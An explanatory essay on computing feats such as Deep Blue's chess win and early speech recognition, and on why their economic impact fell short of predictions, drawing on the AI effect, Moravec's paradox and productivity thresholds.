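# Computing breakthroughs that impressed observers but changed the economy less than predicted

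## What the pattern claims and how it can be tested

Several times since 1950, a computer has done something that people had thought needed high intelligence, such as playing strong chess or translating Russian, and observers have then predicted large changes in work and the economy. In the usual account, the actual changes were smaller or were limited to one trade. The best-known cases are chess programs, speech recognition and computer graphics. Writers often add machine translation, expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz in 2011. Some now cite this history as a reason to discount forecasts about newer artificial intelligence (AI).

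The observation is nearly as old as the field. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in the 1960s of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He saw stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving.

Dreyfus was writing about research, in which programs began well and then stopped improving. The economic version is a separate claim, because research can succeed completely and still change little outside its own field. The claim is that a machine performs an impressive feat, observers predict wide change, and the change turns out smaller than they predicted. Any of these parts can be false in a given case. A case doesn't fit if nobody of standing predicted wide change. If the change came thirty years late, the forecasters were wrong about its timing but not its size. Computer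 graphics fits the claim only loosely, since people were impressed by the picture and not by a feat of reasoning.

### Three judgements that people run together

People who call a breakthrough disappointing may mean that the machine was not really intelligent, that it was narrow (good at one kind of task, with skills that didn't transfer to others), or that it had little effect on the economy. These judgements depend on different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

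Software can be economically useful even when people no longer consider it intelligent. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) listed programs from AI research that read handwritten postcodes, scheduled airport logistics and checked for unusual spending patterns at nine of the top ten American credit-card companies. The magazine observed that once such a program worked, people decided it had never been AI.

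A technology with narrow uses can still be important. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of nuclear weapons, which have few uses but permanently changed warfare and international relations. Their effect was large because the one domain they were used in mattered so much.

A technology can also have broad uses but little visible effect on productivity figures for decades. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared the American economy's response to electricity (which they date from 1894 to 1930) with its response to information technology (from 1971 onward). Industry adopted both widely, but productivity growth tended to be lower in those two eras than in other periods. Growth also slowed at the start of each era, so an economist who judged electricity by the first years of data would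 have considered it a disappointment.

Narrow systems often have small effects partly because of bottlenecks, which are tasks that continue to limit total output after other tasks have become cheap. The economist Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. On his analysis, covering many tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few.

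Narrowness needs a definition, because a method can be general while every product built on it is narrow. The linguist Emily Bender distinguishes several meanings of generalisation. A system may work on data that its builders held back from training. A type of algorithm may suit many tasks, although each system trained with it does only one. Or researchers may want a program that learns as flexibly as a person. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that chess programs, translation software and protein-structure predictors are separate, purpose-built systems, and that the shared label "AI" creates an illusion of one flexible learner. If so, success at chess was never evidence about translation. Her argument is sound for the older episodes but weaker for the large language models that Agrawal and colleagues describe, because one such system works across many professional fields.

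### The AI effect and Moravec's paradox

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* of the "odd paradox" that other disciplines absorb the programs that succeed, while AI researchers keep the unsolved problems. Prospect quoted Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It was the first official match Kasparov had lost, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. Four years later, the magazine American Heritage reported that most people saw the win only as proof that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

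Alan Turing had described the mechanism by 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts that he thought people feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a machine whose behaviour they can explain and predict. The paper treats the AI effect as the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, the readiness to see a mind behind a computer's output, which is named after a 1960s chatbot. An audience could well experience both, overrating a machine's intelligence at the demonstration and underrating it after learning how the machine works.

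Whether the AI effect is a bias is less clear than the phrase "moving the goalposts" suggests. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a lecture on testing AI systems, gives two definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines that do tasks which would require intelligence in a person. On Minsky's definition, a program that beats the champion has succeeded, and withdrawing the credit is unfair. On McCarthy's, it is reasonable to conclude that people were wrong to think the task needed intelligence. This dispute over the meaning of a word has no bearing on how many hours of work the program saved, so a change of mind about intelligence is not evidence that a technology mattered little.

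Moravec's paradox helps explain why the original predictions were too high. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Observers who assume that the same tasks are hard for people and machines will expect a program that can beat a grandmaster to be able to do a clerk's or a cleaner's job.

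Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, suggests that the assumption arises because people call a skill hard when the best are far better at it than the average person. Chess is recent and players vary widely in ability, so it looks harder than sight or muscle control, which natural selection has worked on for so long that nearly everyone is very good at them. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil also uses the paradox to forecast that mathematical research, software engineering and novel writing should be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery, though he calls this picture speculative.

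In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and they mostly avoid tasks that are hopeless for both. The remaining tasks will show a negative relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if the full set does not. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a favourite illustration of the paradox until performance jumped around 2012 and 2013.

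That objection seriously weakens the forecasting rule, but it does much less damage to the paradox as an explanation of past errors. That explanation requires only that human difficulty be a poor guide to machine difficulty, and Erdil and Narayanan largely agree on this.

### What would count as transformative

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has the three features that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so becomes cheaper for its users, and it makes further inventions easier in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it doesn't spread to most sectors, even though the computer it runs on has all three features. Each episode concerns one capability within computing, so that capability can disappoint even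 if there is a computer revolution.

"Transformative" is a looser word. Consultants apply it to almost any new software, while the philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky reserved it in 2016 for AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone address the confusion with a three-level scale. The lowest level is lasting change in a single domain, as with nuclear weapons. The middle level is change across most of life, marked chiefly by a pervasive rise in productivity, as with electricity. The highest is change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The lowest level is too weak for economic purposes, because "transformative" ought to mean a change in output, work or growth across much of an economy, so only the upper two levels remain as thresholds.

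The lower threshold is a gain visible in national productivity, and the higher one is a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose that productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, so that an index starting at 100 reaches about 135 after thirty years. A technology that raises productivity once, by 10 per cent, would bring the index to about 148 instead, while one that permanently lifts growth to 3 per cent a year would bring it to about 243. After only ten years, the index would be roughly 122 in the first case and 134 in the second, and an observer with noisy data might have trouble telling which path the economy was on.

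Economists have proposed figures for the higher threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of at least three to five times the historical rate, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft by the same economists (2024), mentions that other observers use a stricter test, output growth of at least 30 per cent a year, which is about ten times the average of the industrial age. At that pace an economy doubles in under three years. No computing episode since 1950 has come close to it. The claim that speech recognition "was not transformative" therefore says very little if it refers to the higher threshold, but needs evidence if it refers to the lower one.

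The draft also warns against defining the threshold by the share of human tasks that machines can do. Machines probably now do more than 80 per cent of the work people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks.

### Four questions for each episode

The same questions apply to every case. What did the machine do, and under what conditions? Who made predictions about it, and what did they predict? What happened afterwards? When did the person who calls it a disappointment make that judgement?

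The conditions of a demonstration matter because it usually takes place in a closed setting, with fixed rules and clear scoring. Narayanan cites Watson as a system that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in settings that differed from its training.

It matters who predicted what, because forecasts about machines and forecasts about the economy can fail separately. Minsky, a leading researcher, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That was a technical forecast, and we can't infer from its failure whether economists, investors or employers overrated any particular product. Some statements are also too vague to test. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a declaration by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, that AI could reshape the economy at unprecedented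 speed. That claim is a reason to prepare, but no later event would show it to be wrong, because it uses "could" and gives no size or date.

People no longer connect some later uses of a technology with the demonstration that first impressed them. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Brooks called the idea that AI had failed a "stupid myth" and pointed to its use in fuel injection, airport gate assignment and computer-generated film crowds. Brooks ran an AI laboratory and had co-founded a robotics company, so he had an interest in crediting AI with many uses. His list shows that a search under the heading "AI" will miss some of the benefits, though it does not establish how much they were worth.

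Whether a technology fits the pattern can depend on when it is judged. In that same interview, Brooks said that nobody had a clue how to build general object recognition and that the problem needed an Einstein, or three. The breakthrough came about ten years later. The American government's ALPAC report officially declared machine translation a disappointment in 1966, but by 2002 free web services were translating well enough to convey the gist of a document. Expert systems went from early success to disappointment. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recalled in 2012 how a brief burst of business in the 1980s gave way to a long retrenchment known as the "AI winter".

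The table gives an early landmark for each episode and one later verdict with its date. The verdicts are examples, and other observers reached different ones.

| Episode | Early landmark | A later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 1950: Claude Shannon publishes a design for a chess-playing program | 2001: a mass of calculation (American Heritage) |
| Speech recognition | 1952: Bell Labs builds a recogniser of spoken digits | 2002: imperfect, used in niches such as medical and law reporting (Prospect) |
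| Computer graphics | 1963: Ivan Sutherland presents the drawing program Sketchpad | 2002: film characters are AI at work unnoticed (Brooks, in MIT Technology Review) |
| Machine translation | 1954: Georgetown University and IBM translate Russian sentences in public | 1966: great enthusiasm, lacklustre results (ALPAC, as Bender sums it up) |
| Expert systems | 1970s: Stanford researchers build MYCIN, which advises on infections | 2012: a brief flurry, then retrenchment (American Scientist) |
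| IBM Watson | 2011: Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2026: strong in demonstrations, a failure in open settings (Narayanan) |

### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories can establish the order of events and often why a product stalled, but not how common the pattern is, because people remember the cases that make a good story. Surveys guard against hindsight bias by recording what a group expected at a given time, but an expectation can be checked only once its date arrives, and only if it was stated precisely enough.

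Experiments are the best way to find out whether a tool caused a change. A researcher gives the tool to some workers and withholds it from others, and the difference in their results is the effect on that task, among those people, with that version of the tool. The experiment doesn't measure what happens once whole firms rearrange their work around the tool.

Market data cover real use through wages, employment and prices after a product is on sale. But many other things affect wages at the same time, and share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as what has happened. National statistics come closest to testing the claim itself, which is about the economy, but they are the least sensitive measure. A capability may save one industry a great deal of money and still be too small to show up in a national total. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise,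 argue that gross domestic product systematically misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A flat productivity series is therefore good evidence against a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but much weaker evidence that a particular invention did little.

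## Chess programs from 1950 to today

### Why chess became a test of intelligence

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) called the problem "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that solving it would help in attacking more significant ones. He listed machines that might follow, which would design electrical filters and switching circuits, route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages, make simplified military decisions, orchestrate a melody or carry out logical deductions. He thought all of these were possible "in the immediate future" and several were worth considering on economic grounds.

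Claude Shannon chose chess as a starting point because its moves and goal are exactly defined, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. He also noted that people think skilful play requires thought, so a good chess program would force them either to accept that a machine could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Many observers narrowed their idea of thinking after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

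Chess also had prestige. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes a long tradition of treating chess as the highest intellectual accomplishment, and says the computer industry looked for chess players when hiring programmers. Many early researchers played chess themselves.

Historians often quote a stronger claim, that anyone who built a winning program would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger credits the sentence to a 1973 article by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase, but Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Simon had published it in 1958, in "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity". In the 1973 article, reprinted as *Skill in Chess*, Simon and Chase (1988) instead recommend chess to psychologists as a standard task on which knowledge can accumulate,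 as geneticists use the fruit fly.

In 1958 nobody had a program that played well, and the experts expected crude calculation to fail. Shannon had distinguished "type A" programs, which examine every line of play to a fixed depth, from "type B" programs, which pick out promising lines as a person does. He predicted that type A would be slow and weak. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their program to choose good moves for human-like reasons. The argument that a winning machine would reveal something about judgement assumed that only human-like judgement could win, which turned out to be false.

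Simon also predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He made the prediction in an address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In 1967, when the ten years ran out, MacHack Six, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first computer program to beat a person in a tournament game. A machine didn't beat the champion in a match until May 1997, twenty-nine and a half years after Simon's deadline. Because the forecast was about a chess title, its lateness doesn't show whether anyone overrated the economic value of chess programs.

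Later experts overestimated how long it would take. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* that when IBM hired his group in 1989, the group thought a computer could beat the world champion within a few years, while other researchers thought it was decades away.

### How a chess program searches

A chess program needs a way to list the legal moves and score the positions they lead to. Shannon's illustrative scoring formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has an extra knight and five more legal moves, Black has two extra pawns, and no pawns are weak, the score is 3 + 0.5 − 2, or 1.5 in White's favour.

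That score can mislead. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White appears to be 9 points ahead for one move. The program therefore looks ahead and scores the positions at the end of each line. It then works back from those scores to a move using minimax, a rule by which White picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming Black always makes the reply that leads to the lowest.

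Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. That makes nine final positions.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 7 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 4 | 1 |

White plays A because it guarantees a score of at least 3. Move B could lead to the highest score, 9, but Black wouldn't allow it. In a deeper search, the program repeats the calculation at every level, taking the lowest score where Black moves and the highest where White moves, until it reaches the position on the board.

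Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. The program first examines all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of 3. It then looks at the first reply to B and finds a 2. Black can now hold White to 2 or less after B, so B can't be better than A, and the program skips the 9 and the 7 without scoring them. C's first reply gives 6, so C could still be better than A. The second gives 1, which rules C out, and the program skips the last. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and would have scored only five if it had looked at C's 1 first. Several people discovered the method independently, including Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

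The savings grow quickly with depth. With b moves at every turn and an even number d of turns, a full search scores b^d positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 30 legal moves per turn, which Shannon took as typical, looking four turns ahead requires scoring 810,000 positions without pruning and, at best, 1,799 with it.

Pruning does not make perfect play possible. Shannon estimated that a whole game allows about 10^120 variations, and that a machine checking a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs have to stop searching early and rely on the score, so they cannot detect a disaster one turn beyond the search depth. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

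A faster machine lets the same program search further ahead. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take over sixteen minutes at a million positions a second. At Deep Blue's 200 million a second, the same billion positions take five seconds. The 1997 magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* put the gain in search speed since 1985 at 4,000-fold. But even with perfect pruning, each extra turn of depth multiplies the work by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so a 4,000-fold gain in speed adds only about five turns, which was enough in chess.

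Minimax requires conditions that few jobs meet, and a faster processor would not change that. The program must be able to list every legal move, so the rules have to be complete and fixed. Both sides must see the whole position, so minimax in its simple form doesn't work for poker. The program also needs a score for how good an outcome is, based on a clear win or loss. A manager choosing a supplier can't list everything the supplier might do, doesn't know the supplier's costs, and may not learn for years whether the choice was good.

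### The match of 1997

Deep Blue combined a general-purpose IBM supercomputer with about 500 chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed only for chess. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) says each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Campbell said the whole system searched between 100 and 200 million a second and usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side. At 200 million a second, it could search 36 billion positions in the three minutes normally allowed for a move, compared with the 44 that a chess master considered when choosing a move in an experiment Shannon cited.

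Garry Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, and most experts expected him to win again. In the May 1997 rematch in New York, he won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he made a known opening mistake on move 7 and resigned after move 19, in under an hour, which gave Deep Blue the match 3.5–2.5.

Chess specialists were cautious about drawing conclusions from a six-game match. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. He had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. They also pointed out that Deep Blue had not proved itself against other leading grandmasters, and it never did, because IBM refused a rematch and retired the machine. Later programs removed the doubt. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary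 Intel-based computer at about 8 million positions a second, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. It needed only a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed because programmers had found much better ways to choose which lines to search.

The press treated the match as a contest over human dignity. Newsweek's cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand", and Schaeffer and Plaat recalled articles that likened a possible defeat to the blows Galileo and Darwin had dealt to humanity's self-image. The jacket of computer scientist Monty Newborn's book on the match ranked the victory with the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. Others stopped seeing chess as a sign of intelligence, some of them before the rematch. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had remarked in 1996, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." His remark was an example of the AI effect, and he was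 right, since the machine played chess without thinking.

Very little of this commentary was about jobs or output. The economic predictions came mainly from the company that owned the machine.

### What became of the uses IBM named

Shenoy's newspaper report *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*, published two days after the match, listed non-chess work that IBM's computer did: basketball statistics for coaches, data for the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and sifting compounds for drug companies. IndustryWeek added weather forecasting and financial risk. Customers already ran most of these tasks on IBM's supercomputers.

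In July 1997, Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* reported that the technology behind the chess machine would cut the average development time of a drug from twelve years to about six, and that scientists would have the necessary computing power within two years. Computing power grew as promised, and much faster afterwards. But a new medicine still commonly takes more than ten years to reach patients, because clinical trials and regulatory review take up much of that time and faster simulation doesn't shorten them. Those stages are a bottleneck of the kind Ben Jones describes.

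IBM tried to carry the work further. Martin (1999), in *IBM's Deep Computing Institute Combines Best of Both Worlds*, reported a $29 million research programme with more than 120 scientists and technologists, whose first projects included airline staff scheduling and precise weather models. According to Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep*, airline scheduling problems that had once taken hours on a mainframe now took minutes on a laptop, and much of the gain came from better algorithms. The magazine did not trace those algorithms to chess search. Arellano (2006), in *New mission for Deep Blue*, reported that Canadian cancer researchers were using a machine "directly related" to Deep Blue.

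*Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, credits it with wide influence on financial modelling, data mining and drug discovery, but gives no sales figures or savings for any of them. The machine's design is a reason to discount the claim. Its supercomputer half could work on insurance data or molecules, but IBM would have sold such computers without a chess match. The chess chips could only generate and score chess positions. Experience in making many processors work on one problem may have carried over, but nobody has put a value on it.

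IBM clearly gained publicity. Staging the match cost it about $5 million, by Shenoy's account, on top of the millions it had spent on development. IBM estimated the free publicity at $500 million, Schaeffer and Plaat reported, after more than $250 million from the 1996 match, and its share price rose by over $10 to a new high. The $500 million is the company's own guess at the value of the coverage, not revenue, and share prices rise for many reasons. But even if the estimate was ten times too high, the match paid for itself. The Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team* lists promoting IBM's image as a purpose of the project, and describes the business and scientific applications as something the company hoped for.

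### Did chess lead research astray?

Researchers have long called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and reproduces quickly. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) traced the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have said it to placate physicists annoyed at the computer time he used for a chess match.

Ensmenger argues that AI researchers came to favour the questions that chess could help answer, as geneticists had done with the fruit fly. Chess came with a written notation, centuries of recorded games, a numerical rating system and regular tournaments. Minimax suited these conditions very well. It was easy to program (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory) and hard to break, and every new generation of hardware made it stronger. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the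 computer championships of the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely gave up on Shannon's type B. A $100,000 prize for beating the world champion, announced in 1980, narrowed the aim further. In Ensmenger's view, the result was steady progress at tournaments but hardly any new theory of computation or the mind.

McCarthy had made much the same complaint in the journal Science after Deep Blue's victory. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

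The two are more persuasive about what chess programs became than about the harm to other research, because chess never used much of the field's money or staff. Campbell described Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, as a side project that graduate students built with very little money, and the IBM team that followed had about half a dozen members. It is also unclear whether researchers had a workable alternative. Ensmenger suggests that the Asian board game Go, which has far too many possible moves for brute force, might have pushed researchers towards more general methods. But Campbell recalled that the hardware of around 1990 couldn't support large neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights), and that few people saw any benefit in collecting the data to train them. Researchers who focused on Go in 1975 might therefore have made no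 progress.

Defenders of chess also point to its value as a measure. *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's, proposed using the game to quantify how far AI still was from its goals, since human players already had well-established ratings. Most AI research of the period lacked such a measure, but a chess rating tracks progress only at chess. Half a century after Shannon's paper, Jonathan Schaeffer credited Newell and Simon's chess work with fundamental results for AI and cognitive science. This contradicts Ensmenger less than it might appear to, because that work was part of an early attempt to model human players, which the tournament programmers abandoned.

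The best reply to the critics came in 2018, after Ensmenger wrote, when David Silver and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind published the full account of AlphaZero in Science. They gave the program the rules of chess but no human games or advice. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The program plays against itself, using a tree search that relies on these outputs to decide which lines to follow. After each batch of games, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured and its forecasts towards the actual results. Play is random at first and improves with each round.

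After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best conventional programs. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it was in effect the selective type B player that Shannon had wanted. The same method mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each game.

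Shannon had also foreseen the principle. He suggested in 1950 that a higher-level program might adjust the scoring formula according to the results of earlier games, though he judged the known methods impractical. Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way in the 1950s, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program that learned by playing itself. Schaeffer and Plaat reported that Tesauro also helped to tune Deep Blue's scoring. AlphaZero therefore descends from early game programs, but through those for checkers, backgammon and above all Go, the game for which DeepMind had built its predecessor, AlphaGo. This history is better evidence for the value of research on games than for the decades spent on chess in particular. AlphaZero also still needed complete rules, full information and an unambiguous result.

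### Chess after the machines won

By the early 2000s, anyone with a home computer could run a chess program that played near the level of the world champion, and a free program on a phone now plays far above that level. Professional chess has survived, so being outclassed by a machine is not enough to end an occupation.

Players instead used the programs to train. Veselin Topalov prepared for the 2010 world championship on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, according to IBM, which also credits computerised training for much of India's rise in chess. India had three grandmasters in 1997 and 88 by July 2025, and Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in December 2024 at 18. With the software, a talented child no longer has to live near a strong trainer, but it can't be the whole explanation for India's rise, since Indian players also had the example of the former champion Viswanathan Anand and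 growing sponsorship.

Top players have become more accurate, at least as measured by chess programs. Analysts compare each move with the computer's choice and average the loss in hundredths of a pawn. By this measure, errors in recent title matches are much smaller than those of a century ago. Some of this accuracy comes from memory, because players learn long opening sequences that a computer has already checked. Heavy preparation also makes it harder to beat an equally strong opponent. All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match were draws, and Magnus Carlsen kept the title by winning a tie-break of faster games. Some organisers now promote a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players cannot memorise openings.

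Cheating is the clearest harm from chess programs. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in a tournament toilet, and the international federation later banned him for six years. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to the American Hans Niemann. The website Chess.com then reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, though it found no proof that he had cheated in person. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was younger and denied the rest. Organisers now scan players for devices and often delay broadcasts of the moves, and websites pay for staff and software to look for play that matches a computer's too closely.

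Strong chess programs have not driven people away from the game. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures are for accounts rather than active players. The pandemic, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and live streaming probably contributed more to the growth than chess programs did.

Professional players' income has not grown as fast as the audience for chess. The 1990 title match between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov had a prize fund of about $3 million. The 2024 match had $2.5 million, roughly a third as much after inflation, although the Kasparov–Karpov rivalry attracted an unusual amount of sponsorship. Newer sources of income include online events, streaming and tournaments such as the chess competition at the 2025 Esports World Cup, which offered $1.5 million. Most of this money goes to a few famous players, and many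 grandmasters still depend on teaching for a living, as they did before Deep Blue.

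## Speech recognition from 1952 to today

Unlike chess programs, machines that turned speech into text had obvious buyers. Most people speak several times faster than they type, and offices, hospitals and telephone companies paid staff to write down or act on what other people said. Companies have sold speech recognisers since the 1970s, so the economic predictions about them are easier to check than those about chess.

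### Spoken digits and Pierce's letter

In 1952 Bell Labs built Audrey, a machine that recognised spoken digits. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) reported that Audrey got 97 to 99 per cent of one person's digits right at normal speaking speed. An engineer had to adjust the circuit before it did as well with anyone else. (The Computer History Museum's account, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), gives 90 per cent, but the builders' own abstract is the better source.) By 1955 Audrey could also pick out 16 of the 40 basic sounds of English, according to Scientific American's *Ears for Computers* (1955). It filled a rack six feet high, and Bell never sold it. A telephone dial entered the same digits for far less money and worked for every caller.

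IBM's William Dersch demonstrated Shoebox, a machine that responded to spoken digits and arithmetic commands, at a press conference in 1961. According to IBM's *Speech recognition*, he read out a sum, the machine typed the answer, 30, and he declared that it had "understood my voice". Shoebox worked by matching sounds to a very short list of words, and it too remained an experiment.

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, attacked the whole field in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He had chaired the ALPAC committee, whose 1966 report ended most American government funding for machine translation. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea" and wrote that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech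 research, quotes Pierce's complaint that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything.

Pierce also had a scientific argument, which *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because listeners hear only part of what people say and guess the rest. He concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter" was impossible unless the machine had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

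Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work and resumed it only several years later, with a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Outside IBM, he writes, most American researchers spent the following decade on small vocabularies of isolated words or left the field. His account needs some qualification, since the Pentagon began a large programme on continuous speech only two years after the letter.

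Pierce was right that listeners guess much of what they hear, but he overestimated how much a machine must know to guess usefully. The dictation programs of the 1990s guessed words using counts of word sequences, and they could not have answered a simple question about the text they typed. Pierce's 1969 letter also does not fit the usual story of inflated hopes, because he was one of the most influential people in the field and he expected too little.

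### The Pentagon's programme and Harpy

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, head of the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a five-year speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, among them Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words on one restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year to the programme.

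The advisers set the goal of a system that would misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. In September 1976 Harpy, a program by Bruce Lowerre at Carnegie Mellon University, met both limits. Reddy, whose group developed it, reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the program had a vocabulary of 1,011 words for requesting documents, got 3 per cent of words wrong and misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences. Harpy needed about a tenth of the permitted computation, though each sentence still cost about $5 to process.

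Harpy stored every permitted sentence as a path through one network of sounds. As speech came in, it kept the best-matching path and any that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest, a method called beam search. Unlike alpha-beta pruning in chess, beam search can change the answer, because it may discard the correct sentence if its opening words match badly.

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". DARPA cancelled the planned follow-on anyway. Nobody had settled the details of testing in advance, and some of the agency's managers believed the programme had missed its goals. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

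### Counting the errors

Researchers now score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please send the signed form to our office in Leeds", and the machine prints "please send the sign form to our office Leeds today". The transcript has one wrong word ("sign"), one missing ("in") and one added ("today"), which is three errors in ten spoken words, or 30 per cent. The measure counts all words equally, so dropping "not" from a doctor's note counts the same as dropping "the".

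A low word error rate can still leave mistakes in many sentences. If a program gets each word right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, it gets a 20-word sentence entirely right with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so nearly two sentences in three contain a mistake. At 99 per cent accuracy, about 18 per cent do. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more sentences are free of mistakes than this calculation suggests, but the user still has to read every sentence to find the bad ones.

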